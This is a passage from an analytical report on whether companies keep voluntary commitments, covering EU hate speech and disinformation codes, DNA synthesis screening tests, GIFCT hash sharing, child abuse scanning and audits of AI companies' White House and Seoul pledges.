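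Other evidence makes this theory less convincing. The European Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022) says that performance under the code would set a benchmark for how the largest platforms tackled hate speech under the DSA, which gave those platforms a reason to keep performing well. Companies facing the same law also changed in different directions. TikTok, which had joined in 2020, raised the share of notices it reviewed within a day from 82.5% to 91.7%, and YouTube's removal rate rose by more than 30 percentage points in a year. If companies had only been waiting for the law, their performance should have recovered once it applied to the largest platforms in August 2023. But Michalon reports that campaign groups' tests during 2023 and 2024 found most platforms well short of their commitments, though those tests used a different design.

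A shortage of moderators may also explain the poor results. Two commissioners urged the companies in November 2022 to devote enough resources to the code, but neither cited any staffing figures. Elon Musk had cut much of Twitter's staff earlier that month, but this could not have affected the results because the fieldwork had ended on 13 May. The pandemic may have stretched moderators in 2021, but it is a weaker explanation for the larger fall in speed a year later.

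Changes in the sample probably explain little of the 2022 decline. The number of organisations and countries hardly changed from the previous year, and TikTok was the only company that got faster. Testers sent 24% of notices through the trusted channel in 2022, down from 37% in 2018. But the removal rates of the two channels differed by only 4.8 percentage points in 2018, and with that gap the shift would have lowered the average removal rate by less than one point.

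According to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2019), platforms removed 85.5% of reported posts calling for murder or violence in the 2018 round. By 2021 the figure was 69%, and in 2022 it was 69.6%. The removal rate for posts that used defamatory words or pictures barely changed, from 58.5% in 2018 to 59.3% in 2022. This pattern looks more like a lack of attention or capacity than greater care about free expression, which should have led companies to leave up more of the insults while still removing the threats. Moderators may have been overstretched, or managers may no longer have given the code priority.

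### Whether the companies knew

A test of a company's ordinary conduct works only if the company doesn't know about it. The Commission kept the exact dates secret but told the companies roughly when to expect each round. Campaigners told Michalon that the companies could also detect an unusual pattern of notices. One campaigner said that in the companies' European offices "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during the testing period. A Commission official accepted that the companies probably knew when they were being tested but doubted that this changed their behavior.

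Several campaign groups ran their own tests outside the official rounds. Michalon compared data that members of one project, sCAN, had collected in two official rounds with data from two rounds of their own. With few exceptions, each company removed a larger share of posts within 24 hours during the official rounds. In a later "shadow" exercise in 2021, the companies also mostly did worse than in the official test.

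These comparisons support the campaigners' suspicion but don't prove it. The unofficial tests took place at different times from the official ones and often in fewer countries, and results varied greatly between countries. In one set of tests, platforms assessed 98% of the notices from Slovakia and 2% of those from Romania. The campaigners also had an interest in finding fault, as the Commission and the companies had in finding success. Even so, the official figures probably show what the companies could do when they tried, which was better than what users usually got.

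The groups had limited faith in the exercise. In 2019 they rated how accurately the official reports represented platforms' usual conduct at an average of 2.70 out of 5, and in 2022 at 2.74. They kept taking part because it brought them into contact with the companies. TikTok, for example, approached them after joining the code to offer trusted flagger status. This contact may have improved moderation in ways the percentages don't measure, but it also meant that the testers depended on the companies for access while testing them.

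### What a removal rate leaves out

The testers reported only posts they thought were illegal, so a company that deleted every reported post would have scored 100%. The Commission's method did not include reporting lawful posts to see whether they stayed up, so it could not count wrongful removals. It also had no court or independent lawyer to decide which reported posts were illegal, so a removal rate of 70% could be too low or too high. The Commission recognised part of this problem in 2019, when it called a rate of 72% satisfactory because some of the reported posts might be legal.

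Free-expression critics' deeper objection was that the Commission could use the code to restrict speech through companies. In legal research cited by Michalon, Kuczerawy asked in 2017 whether the code was "state interference by proxy", and Coche wrote in 2018 of "privatised enforcement". A government needs a law to ban a post, and the person who wrote it can go to court. Under the code, the Commission pressed companies to act quickly, and they applied their own rules first, which may forbid more than the law does. A user could lose a lawful post without a judge considering it, and would struggle to hold the Commission responsible for a company's decision. Publishing removal rates added to the pressure, since a company looked better the more it deleted.

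The Commission's own documents support part of this case. In 2017 it still listed counter-notices, which let users defend their posts, among the procedures that future EU requirements should include. The digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now had left the Commission's discussions in 2016, objecting that it had excluded campaigners from writing the code.

Defenders can reply that the code covered only speech that was already a crime. Wahl (2018), in *Application of Code of Conduct Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online Positive*, points out that the code was not legally binding and gave governments no right to take anything down. The Commission also argued that reviewers were careful, because they removed calls for violence more often than insults. This shows that reviewers made distinctions, but they could still have drawn the line in the wrong place. The critics were right that the code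 created a risk of wrongful removal, but nobody collected data on how often it happened.

The tests are also a poor measure of harm. They don't count the hateful posts that nobody reports or the people who see a post before it is removed. Hate speech on a platform could double even if the platform reviewed every notice within an hour.

### From voluntary code to the Digital Services Act

The Commission and the companies began rewriting the code in March 2023 to fit the DSA. Campaign groups asked to join the talks, but the Commission refused, although the DSA lists civil society among those who should help draw up such codes. The Commission also called off the official tests in 2023 and 2024, so almost three and a half years passed between one official test and the next. One campaigner told Michalon that the Commission did not want to put extra pressure on companies during the negotiation.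 Instead, the Commission paid INACH, a network of groups that combat online hate, to run unofficial tests.

On 20 January 2025, at the companies' request, the Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed the revised code under Article 45 of the DSA, making it a form of co-regulation. According to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026), seven of the 12 signatories are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU: Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Snapchat, TikTok, X (formerly Twitter) and YouTube. Independent auditors must check every year whether these seven are keeping to the code. Regulators also use the code as a benchmark when they assess whether the seven have done enough about the risks on their services. The code has no such legal weight for the five smaller signatories, such as Twitch and Dailymotion.

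The revision answered few of the critics' concerns. Lacourt, of the European Audiovisual Observatory, explains that the code now covers anything a country's law defines as hate speech, even if that law goes beyond the common EU definition. The DSA gives users more protection by requiring platforms to explain why they removed a post and to handle appeals.

The first test under the revised code ran from early November to mid-December 2025. The Commission, which calls the exercise "mystery shopping", published the results in April 2026. The target is still to review a majority of notices within 24 hours, which the Commission now defines as at least 50%. Every signatory agreed to take part, but only Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube received relevant notices, so the test provides no evidence about the other seven.

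Electron Libre's *Online hate moderation* reports that, overall, platforms reviewed 57.7% of notices within 24 hours and removed 60.6% of reported posts. INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026) gives the testers' own count for each platform, excluding two organisations whose data were not ready.

| Platform | Reviewed within 24 hours | No sign of any review | Removed after an ordinary user's notice |
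|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 82.2% | 0% | 39.2% |
| TikTok | 76.9% | 18.5% | 61.6% |
| Facebook | 72.3% | 4.9% | 60.4% |
| X | 55.0% | 40.8% | 53% |
| YouTube | 19.9% | 74.1% | 26.9% |

The Commission concluded that the platforms had maintained their commitment to review most notices within a day, but by INACH's figures YouTube missed the target by 30 percentage points. The difference may come from how the Commission and INACH treated disputed notices. Every tested platform except X said that a significant share of the cases were errors or open to dispute, and the Commission attributes many of the errors to testers using the wrong reporting channel. INACH confirms that its members used a mix of the normal reporting tool, the button for content that is illegal under the DSA, and their own trusted channels. YouTube may therefore have ignored illegal posts, or the testers may have sent notices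 in a form that it didn't treat as legal complaints.

Instagram reviewed notices fastest but left most of the posts up. Some platforms took intermediate steps, such as hiding a post in one country but not elsewhere, which makes the removal rate harder to interpret.

Electron Libre describes the 2025 removal rate as a slight decline from 2022. The Commission says its method has changed too much to compare the results with earlier rounds, and the confusion over reporting channels is a good reason to believe it. INACH found the results considerably better than in its own exercise the year before. That is encouraging, but the testers didn't all report posts in the same way. Nobody can yet say whether legal backing has made the companies keep the promise more reliably. A second round using the same method would provide the first real evidence.

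### The test of DNA suppliers

DNA suppliers have faced outside tests for longer than social media companies have. EBRC reports that screening attracted considerable attention in 2006, after a Guardian reporter had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat.

Kevin Esvelt's team at MIT ran a much larger test in October 2023 to find out how well the United States could control access to pandemic viruses, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *MIT researchers ordered and combined parts of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus*. With the FBI's approval, the team placed orders with 38 suppliers for DNA fragments related to the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. Esvelt (2024) told a Senate committee in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* that 36 of the suppliers shipped the fragments.

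Membership of the industry's screening consortium, the IGSC, made little difference. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024) reports that 12 of the 13 IGSC members tested shipped the DNA, and that only one company asked for proof of biosafety approval.

Esvelt stressed that the suppliers had broken no law and that, by the industry's account, it had asked Congress to regulate it. He said suppliers don't want to sell harmful DNA to people without authorisation, but nobody tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate. Before the test, James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who chairs the IGSC's board, had similarly complained in Popular Science's *It’s easier than ever to make DNA from scratch* that the industry had no certification and "no outside body checking to see how well your system does". The lack of rules is a convenient excuse for the companies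 that failed the test, but only a partial one, because one supplier did ask for proof of approval and the others could have done the same without a law.

The result does not show that 12 members broke their promise. The IGSC's original protocol required them to refuse an order for a complete virus on the government's list, and each had shipped only fragments. Each supplier also sees only its own orders. So even if every company followed its procedure and none was free riding, they could still fail at their shared purpose of keeping dangerous viruses from people with no authority to have them.

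Removing one illegal post does some good whatever other platforms do, so hate speech notices don't have this weakness. DNA screening needs rules that cover all suppliers, which could set up an authority to vouch for customers or require records that investigators can compare across suppliers. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* asks for records as well as screening, partly because a single order may look harmless.

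The test was a single exercise, and Esvelt had an interest in its outcome because he is one of the developers of SecureDNA, a rival approach to screening described in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024). However, SecureDNA is free, and there is little room for interpretation in whether a supplier shipped a package. It is less clear how dangerous the failure was. Before the test, several scientists told Popular Science that Esvelt exaggerated how easily someone could make a virus and use it in an attack. The test doesn't settle that argument, because it measured only whether suppliers would ship.

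Publishing test results by company may have worked for online platforms, but it is risky for DNA suppliers because it could show an attacker where to buy. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Sentinel Bio wants 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, but it also wants disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a malicious customer can't easily tell which suppliers are weak. The American policy of November 2026 calls for a public list of approved suppliers, which is hard to reconcile with that second goal.

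If the public can't see who failed, a customer, funder or regulator has to learn the results privately and act on them. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes further tests, planned for 2024 and 2025, with suppliers and security agencies helping to design them. Their help should reduce disputes like those over the 2025 hate speech notices, but suppliers who help design a test may also learn which orders to look out for.

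## Before and after: what platforms did when pressure on them changed

Outside tests measure what a company does but seldom show why. The reason is sometimes easier to see when an event changes one pressure on companies and leaves most of the others the same, which social scientists call a natural experiment. Online platforms have been through several. Twitter got a new owner in 2022. In January 2025, a new American president took office in the same week that large platforms' revised promises under an EU code became public. In 2020 and again in 2026, EU privacy law left companies without clear permission to search private messages for images of child abuse.

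Each of these events changed more than one thing. A new owner may also dismiss staff, and an election can change what managers want as well as what they fear. The most useful comparisons are therefore with companies, countries or promises that the event did not affect.

### The disinformation code

Hermanns (2025), in *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*, describes the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation as a self-regulatory instrument dating from 2018. Facebook, Google and Twitter were among the first to sign. Their loosely worded promises included labelling political advertisements, acting against fake accounts and supporting research. The European Commission assessed the code in 2020 and found that companies had applied it unevenly and that it lacked shared definitions and good measures of success. The Commission then asked for stronger commitments.

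The 2022 version was much more detailed, with 44 commitments divided into 128 measures. Platforms were to report figures such as how many researchers had applied for their data and how many they had turned down. Each company could still choose which measures to sign up to.

Companies did not always supply the information. Nine academics reviewed the first reports from Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter and judged that 55% of the answers about policies and practices were missing or incomplete, according to The Journal's *Major internet companies not doing enough to combat misinformation, report finds*. The research group EU DisinfoLab (2026) complains that a company could take part in the code, claim to respect it and still fail to reduce the risks. *Accountability in name only* surveyed fact-checkers in 21 EU countries and found that they had little idea how their work influenced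 platforms' decisions. This fits Meyer and Rowan's account of policies adopted for display, though missing answers could also mean that a company was doing the work and reporting it badly.

### Twitter's exit

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and the company left the code in 2023. The other four large companies faced the same Commission and the same approaching law, the DSA, but all stayed, so the change of owner is the most likely cause. It is less clear how this led to the exit, because Musk also dismissed much of the staff. He may have objected to the code, or the company may have had too few people left to carry it out.

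Under Musk, the company, now called X, stayed in the hate speech code and signed the revised version in January 2025. Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part* reported that a few weeks later X was the only major platform that did not agree to bring its disinformation commitments under the DSA. The hate speech code covers illegal posts, which platforms have to deal with anyway once they know about them. Much disinformation is lawful, and Musk said when he bought Twitter that he wanted to allow more lawful speech. The promise he gave up had less legal backing, and he also had more reason to dislike it, so this case can't show which mattered more.

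The other companies did not immediately leave the code when Twitter did, even though a rival was no longer committed to it. Their formal commitments stayed much the same until the code's legal status was about to change.

### What companies dropped before the code became law

In 2024 the Commission and the companies began turning the code into a form of co-regulation under the DSA. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* (2025) explains that joining would remain optional, but the largest platforms would face yearly audits of the commitments they had chosen, as under the revised hate speech code. After a bad audit, a platform would have a month to act on the auditors' recommendations and report back. A platform that rejected a measure would have to show that it was addressing the risk at least as well in another way.

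Before this took effect, the companies revised their lists of commitments, and the Commission published the revised lists on 22 January 2025. Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025) counted the measures that 11 Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok services had signed up to before and after the revision.

| Part of the code | Measures in 2022 | Measures in 2025 | Change |
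|---|---|---|---|
| Work with fact-checkers | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Keeping advertising money from disinformation | 73 | 45 | −38% |
| Tools and information for users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| Action against fake accounts and other manipulation | 47 | 42 | −11% |
| Reporting, monitoring and meetings | 365 | 313 | −14% |
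| All measures | 855 | 586 | −31% |

The total understates the change because it includes measures on reporting, monitoring and meetings. Without these, the number of measures fell by 44%. More than half of the measures that platforms kept were about running the code rather than tackling disinformation. The total also gives every measure equal weight, so a promise to attend a joint task force counts as much as a promise to pay fact-checkers.

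Some of the cuts may have been harmless. Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped measures on political advertising, saying they did not allow it. Democracy Reporting International replies that bans must also be enforced, and that political actors got around TikTok's ban during recent elections in Romania. All the platforms dropped a promise to fund and work with an independent body that would vet researchers. That promise had become partly redundant because the DSA already required national regulators to vet researchers seeking certain data.

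Other cuts are easier to attribute to the coming audits. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, cited "auditing challenges" when it withdrew from several measures, and said that terms such as "media literacy" were too vague. It had accepted the same terms in 2022, when no auditor was going to interpret them. LinkedIn also said that working with fact-checkers was out of proportion to its risks, but in its own risk assessment it had rated the danger from election misinformation as high and listed outside fact-checkers among its safeguards.

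American politics is the main rival explanation. Donald Trump returned to office two days before the new lists came out, and many of his supporters regarded fact-checking as censorship. That could explain why fact-checking was cut most, but it doesn't explain which companies made the largest cuts. Microsoft's three services each dropped more than half of their measures, while Facebook and Instagram dropped about 15%, even though Meta, their owner, had publicly turned against fact-checking two weeks earlier. If politics had been the main cause, Meta should have been among the companies that cut most. The coming audits seem a better explanation for the cuts as a whole, though politics may have made the cuts easier to announce.

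The cuts may also have changed less in practice than on paper. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), from a European association of fact-checkers, says that some platforms were officially abandoning commitments they had ignored for years. Fact-checkers have an interest in this dispute because platforms are among their customers, and Democracy Reporting International has signed the code. But if they are right about the earlier neglect, the new lists of commitments at least matched what platforms were doing more closely.

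A company that expects an audit can protect itself by promising less. Potoski and Prakash expected a scheme's strictness to keep companies out, but here most companies stayed in and signed up to fewer measures. A count of members would not show that change.

TikTok kept some of its commitments on fact-checking, but only "on the condition that other signatories providing similar services do likewise". One would expect this condition from a company that is willing to pay for fact-checking only if its competitors do too, though companies rarely put such reasoning in writing. It also means that one more withdrawal could lead to another.

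The legal change took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the European Commission. The largest platforms report every six months, and Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* (2026) describes the latest round. A short list of audited promises could achieve more than a long list that nobody checks. To test this, researchers would need to compare what the platforms did before and after the audits began, but the companies' patchy early reports make that difficult.

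### Meta's two policies on fact-checking

Starting in 2016, Meta paid independent organisations to rate the accuracy of Facebook posts. It added warnings to posts they rated false and showed those posts to fewer people. On 7 January 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that Meta would end the programme in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, in which users write corrections and the platform displays those that people with differing views rate as helpful.

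In a video, Zuckerberg said that fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created. He also said that Meta's moderation systems had become too complicated and made too many mistakes, and that the recent election felt like a cultural turning point towards free speech. Fact-checkers replied that they had never removed a post, because Meta decided what to do with their ratings. Other critics thought he was trying to please Trump, who had threatened him with prison. Trump answered "Probably" when a reporter asked whether Zuckerberg was responding to those threats.

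Both explanations fit Meta's decision in the United States, so it helps to compare what the company did in Europe. In the same month, under the same management, Facebook and Instagram each kept nine of their 11 fact-checking measures under the EU code. Meta noted that it would keep them under review in light of changes such as Community Notes. If Zuckerberg had acted only because he thought fact-checkers were biased, he would have had a reason to stop using them in Europe too.

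European law may explain why Meta kept fact-checking in Europe, since dropping it would have obliged the company to show that Community Notes worked just as well. But Meta also kept fact-checking at the time in countries with no equivalent of the DSA, so it may have been trying out the new system in the United States first. Zuckerberg had also said that the loss of trust was worst there.

Google's conduct weakens the legal explanation further. YouTube and Google Search were subject to the same European law as Facebook, yet Google dropped all fact-checking measures for both. It said that the measures were not "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" for its services and that it had other ways to help users judge accuracy, but did not list them. The law evidently allowed companies to drop such measures. Doing so may have been harder for Meta, because it would have been closing a large programme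 that regulators already knew about.

The comparison shows that Meta's low opinion of fact-checkers was not enough to end its programme everywhere. It can't separate the effects of European law and American politics, because Meta faced more legal pressure in Europe and more political pressure in the United States.

### A shared database of terrorist material

Two older commitments held up better during these years. Both use hashes, strings of numbers that software computes from an image or video. A company can use a hash to recognise a copy of a known file without keeping the file or seeing the original.

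Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017 to share such hashes. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) explains how its database works:

1. A member finds terrorist material on its platform and computes a hash from it.
2. If the material meets GIFCT's criteria, the member adds the hash to the database, without sharing any data about the user who posted it.
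3. When someone uploads a file to another member's platform, that platform can compute a hash and look for a match.
4. The second company decides for itself what to do about any match.

GIFCT's membership grew to 39 platforms by the end of 2025. A record seven joined that year, including TikTok, Roblox and the AI company Anthropic. In the same year, several large platforms cut back their promises on disinformation.

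To join GIFCT, a company must publicly ban terrorist activity, give users a way to report posts and appeal decisions, publish regular transparency reports and publicly commit to human rights. In 2025, three companies working towards these criteria published their first transparency reports. The result is modest, but it shows companies doing something new in order to join.

GIFCT members don't have to use its database or remove the material they find, so even long membership is weak evidence that a company does either. GIFCT lists 23 companies and services that have connected to the database or are connecting to it. TikTok, Snap and Roblox are not among them, though they had only recently joined.

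Members can comment on each other's hashes, but by the end of 2025 only about 2% of the hashes had any feedback. Most of that feedback agreed with the original label, but this is weak evidence that the other 98% are labelled correctly. Outsiders can't check them, because only GIFCT and members that have signed an agreement may use the database. About three quarters of the labels describing behaviour are for glorifying terrorist acts, which takes more judgement to identify than, say, a credible threat of an attack. A hash also carries no context, so a clip from a propaganda video could match whether a supporter or a journalist posted it. GIFCT leaves the final decision to each platform partly for such reasons, but a busy moderator might trust the match.

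The size of the database is a poor guide to its value. It held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, but these came from only 408,000 distinct items, because users crop, shorten and re-record the same footage. One killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022 accounts for nearly 120,000 hashes. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2024* reported the same number of distinct items, although members added about 123,500 hashes in the following year. Most of the additions may have been new versions of old material, or members may have deleted about as many items as they added.

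GIFCT has tried to answer some of these concerns. According to its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, researchers at an American terrorism research centre recommended ways to make the database more accurate and transparent, and GIFCT planned to implement them during 2025. Company control of GIFCT is a deeper problem. New_ Public's *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* points out that members fund GIFCT and employees of the founding companies govern it, so it has little power or incentive to challenge them. A company can also cite its membership as proof that it has met its responsibilities. GIFCT has since added two elected members to its board, but both seats went to platforms, Discord and Twitch.

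GIFCT's members can do little about one another, as the case of X shows. BusinessWorld's *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk’s X membership threatens its credibility* reports that, after X changed hands, other members thought its place on the board was damaging GIFCT's credibility because Hamas material was circulating on the platform. This is the problem of shared reputation that Barnett and King described. But X remained a member until 2025, when it left, in GIFCT's words, "to focus on its internal trust and safety efforts".

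### Searching for images of child abuse

American law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they learn of it, but not to search for it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to police forces around the world. A company could therefore avoid most of the work by not searching. Even so, more than 1,900 companies now report to NCMEC, according to Thorn's *A new child safety gap in Europe and why it matters everywhere*. Some of them may not search, since a company can also learn of an image from a user's complaint.

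Changes in European law have twice tested this promise. In December 2020, EU privacy rules began to apply to messaging services without clearly permitting them to scan for abuse images, and Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU. *EU Failure on Child Safety* (2026), by the IWF, a British charity that verifies abuse images and campaigns for wider detection, says reports from the EU fell by 58% in 18 weeks. In 2021 the EU passed a temporary exemption that allowed companies to scan voluntarily.

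Abuse is unlikely to have fallen by more than half in four months, so the drop almost certainly means that companies were searching for it less. Their legal risk had changed, while their opposition to child abuse and the cost of the software had not. This unusually clear comparison shows that a legal obstacle can quickly interrupt a measure that companies otherwise support.

The exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament voted against another extension. This time, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said in a joint statement the same day that they would "continue to take voluntary action" (reproduced in Microsoft's *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety*, 2026).

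People disagreed about whether this was legal. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026) said that platforms could no longer voluntarily detect the material in the EU. The IWF said that no rule explicitly prohibited detection but that companies lacked legal certainty. Meister's *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (2026), a report for the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, said that some companies relied on other legal grounds, such as the DSA and their own terms of service.

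Germany's federal police had warned of a drastic fall in reports. Meister obtained the monthly figures and found that the police were still receiving more than 500 a day from NCMEC. The number had fallen slightly, but it had always fluctuated, and the police told him they could not yet link the decrease to the lapse. Their president had meanwhile told reporters of a noticeable decrease, according to osna.fm's *Niedersachsen Pushes for European Framework to Combat Online Child Abuse*. Both statements could be true if the fall was modest. Each side had a reason to present the figures as it did, since the police wanted the exemption back and netzpolitik.org opposes scanning. The German figures show nothing like the 58% drop of 2020.

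The companies seem to have taken some legal risk to keep this promise. The risk may not have been large, because they had good reason to expect the EU to restore the exemption, which it did within four months. CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) reports that governments gave their final approval on 23 July and the exemption will last until 3 April 2028.

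### Mistakes and privacy

Critics object to the results of scanning and to the scanning itself, in which software examines the messages of people whom nobody suspects of a crime. The IWF replies that matching against verified hashes is highly targeted, and that no person sees a message unless the software flags it. But the exemption also covers tools that look for new images and for signs that an adult is grooming a child. These tools have to estimate what something is rather than match it to a known file, which leaves more room for error.

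Only slightly more than half of the NCMEC reports that reach the German police concern anything criminal under German law. A member of the German parliament called the rest false reports and an intrusion into privacy, particularly that of minors. Some may instead reflect differences between national laws or too little information to build a case. The police also make mistakes with such material. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes how the federal police accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography because of two legal YouTube videos, and admitted the error only after Meister asked about it.

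These errors result partly from the incentives. A company that knowingly fails to report an abuse image breaks American law and risks a scandal, but if it reports an innocent family photograph, the user and the police suffer most of the consequences. A commitment can therefore last even if it is badly calibrated, because the people it harms by mistake have little influence over it.

### Why the shared tools lasted

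Cost is one likely reason. Once a shared list exists, a company can check uploads against it without judging every image from scratch. Fact-checking depends on people who must be paid to keep investigating new claims in many languages.

Companies also agree more about the harm of sexual images of children and terrorist content than about the harm of disinformation. Sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere, and no political party defends them. Terrorism is more contested, so GIFCT started with a narrow list of groups under UN sanctions, mainly al-Qaeda and Islamic State. It broadened its criteria after an attacker in Christchurch, New Zealand, livestreamed his killings in 2019, but still limits them to what most of its members agree on. Companies had no such agreement on disinformation. A new owner or government could regard the same measure as censorship, and in the United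 States both did.

Companies did not have to search for child abuse images, but American law required them to report what they found, and by 2026 the DSA made them liable for illegal material they knew about and left up. IWF's *‘Irresponsible failure’* mentions this liability among the difficulties companies faced during the gap. The liability may help explain why they kept searching in 2026, whereas reports had collapsed in 2020, before the DSA existed. They had also promised publicly to continue and had five more years of experience with the tools.

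These advantages usually came together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Two events help slightly to separate their effects. X left GIFCT even though membership was cheap, so low cost is not enough to keep an unwilling company in a scheme. Reports fell in 2020 even though companies agreed about the harm and already had the software, which suggests that agreement and low cost are not enough when the law is an obstacle.

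A promise to search messages can become less effective as products change. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that the restored exemption excludes services with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp and Signal. Only the sender and the recipient can read messages on these services, so the company can't check them on its own servers. The IWF wants the sender's device to check each image before encrypting it, which privacy campaigners regard as another form of surveillance. If more services adopt encryption without such a check, companies could keep their promise to search wherever they can and still find less each year.

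## Audits of what AI companies published about their pledges

Outsiders can report a hateful post to an online platform and see whether it is removed, but they can't see how an AI company secures its models or what its managers did about a worrying test result. Researchers checking whether AI companies kept their safety pledges have therefore relied mostly on documents. They take a list of promises, search a company's publications for evidence that it kept each one, and add up a score.

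### Scoring the White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House AI commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. All 16 made essentially the same eight commitments, which they intended to follow until regulations covered the same issues.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the exact words of the pledges. A company earned a point if, by the end of 2024, it had published enough to show that it had met the indicator. The researchers counted only the companies' own disclosures, not leaks, news reports or outside analysis. Two of them separately judged every company on every indicator. They agreed in 76% of the 480 cases, and the whole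 team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on what models can do and how safe they are | 64% |
| Researching risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
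| Having people attack a model to find its flaws (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score is partly an artifact of the scoring method. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, so they automatically got the points for marking such content. The other eight averaged 84%, still higher than the score for any other commitment.

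Weight security had the lowest average score, at either 17% or 23% depending on which of the study's two conflicting scores for Palantir is used. The summary lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, which gives an average of 17%. The detailed results give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero.

### What a missing document means

A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate document. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could protect its model weights perfectly and still score zero, and it has a good reason to keep the details of its security secret. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that for each indicator on weight security, at least one company had disclosed enough to earn the point. The other companies could therefore probably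 have disclosed more without much risk. This makes their failure to do so harder to excuse, but it doesn't show that they left their weights unprotected.

Some companies may also have scored zero for models the pledges didn't cover. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version only to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, but the researchers scored each company's flagship model. Some signatories largely didn't develop models, so a promise to secure model weights made little sense for them.

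The pledge to report publicly differs from the others because a company that publishes nothing has broken it. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only five published safety evaluations. We would expect this if companies mainly keep the profitable parts of a promise.

A point can also be misleading. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with the charity Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse images. The researchers credited any helpful step, even when the company did something else that undermined it. They concluded that a promise as broad as "protecting children" may not mean much.

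An earlier check, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, shows how much a company's score depends on the scorer's standard. A year after the first companies signed, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman found that most of them were technically meeting most commitments, though often weakly. For example, OpenAI's scheme for rewarding people who reported flaws excluded flaws in its models. Wang and colleagues, whose evidence extended about five months later, gave OpenAI full marks for the same commitment. OpenAI may have widened its scheme, or Wang and colleagues may have scored it more leniently. Stein-Perlman thought the commitment was worded so vaguely that a scheme with many exclusions "arguably complies".

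### Why early signatories scored higher

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint safety body, averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. These differences alone don't show that committing early made companies more careful, or that the Forum's members held each other to their pledges.

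However, the same six companies produce both gaps, because all six members of the Forum at the end of 2024 had signed the pledges in July 2023. Inflection, the only other early signatory, scored 37%, below the September group's average, so signing early evidently did little to raise its score. The scores can't separate the effect of signing early from that of joining the Forum.

A selection effect could explain most of the difference. The six members were building some of the most advanced models, employed researchers who publish, and had more reason than a business software company to show officials that they were careful. They would probably have disclosed more about safety even if the White House had not asked. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better.

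The researchers also gave companies a point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, so Forum membership itself raised a company's score. That point added only about 3 percentage points, which explains little of the gap of 34 percentage points. The technical guidance that the Forum publishes on safety practices may also have helped its members keep their promises.

Detecting such an effect would require scores from before the companies joined. Researchers could have compared what Amazon and Meta disclosed before and after they joined the Forum in May 2024, but this study scored every company only once. Its search also went back to the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn a point for something it had published months before it signed.

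### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that is easier to check. According to the law firm Freshfields, each agreed to publish a safety framework setting out the thresholds at which it would consider risks intolerable and how it would stay below them. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies had to publish the details before the next major summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that other companies joined later, bringing the total to 20.

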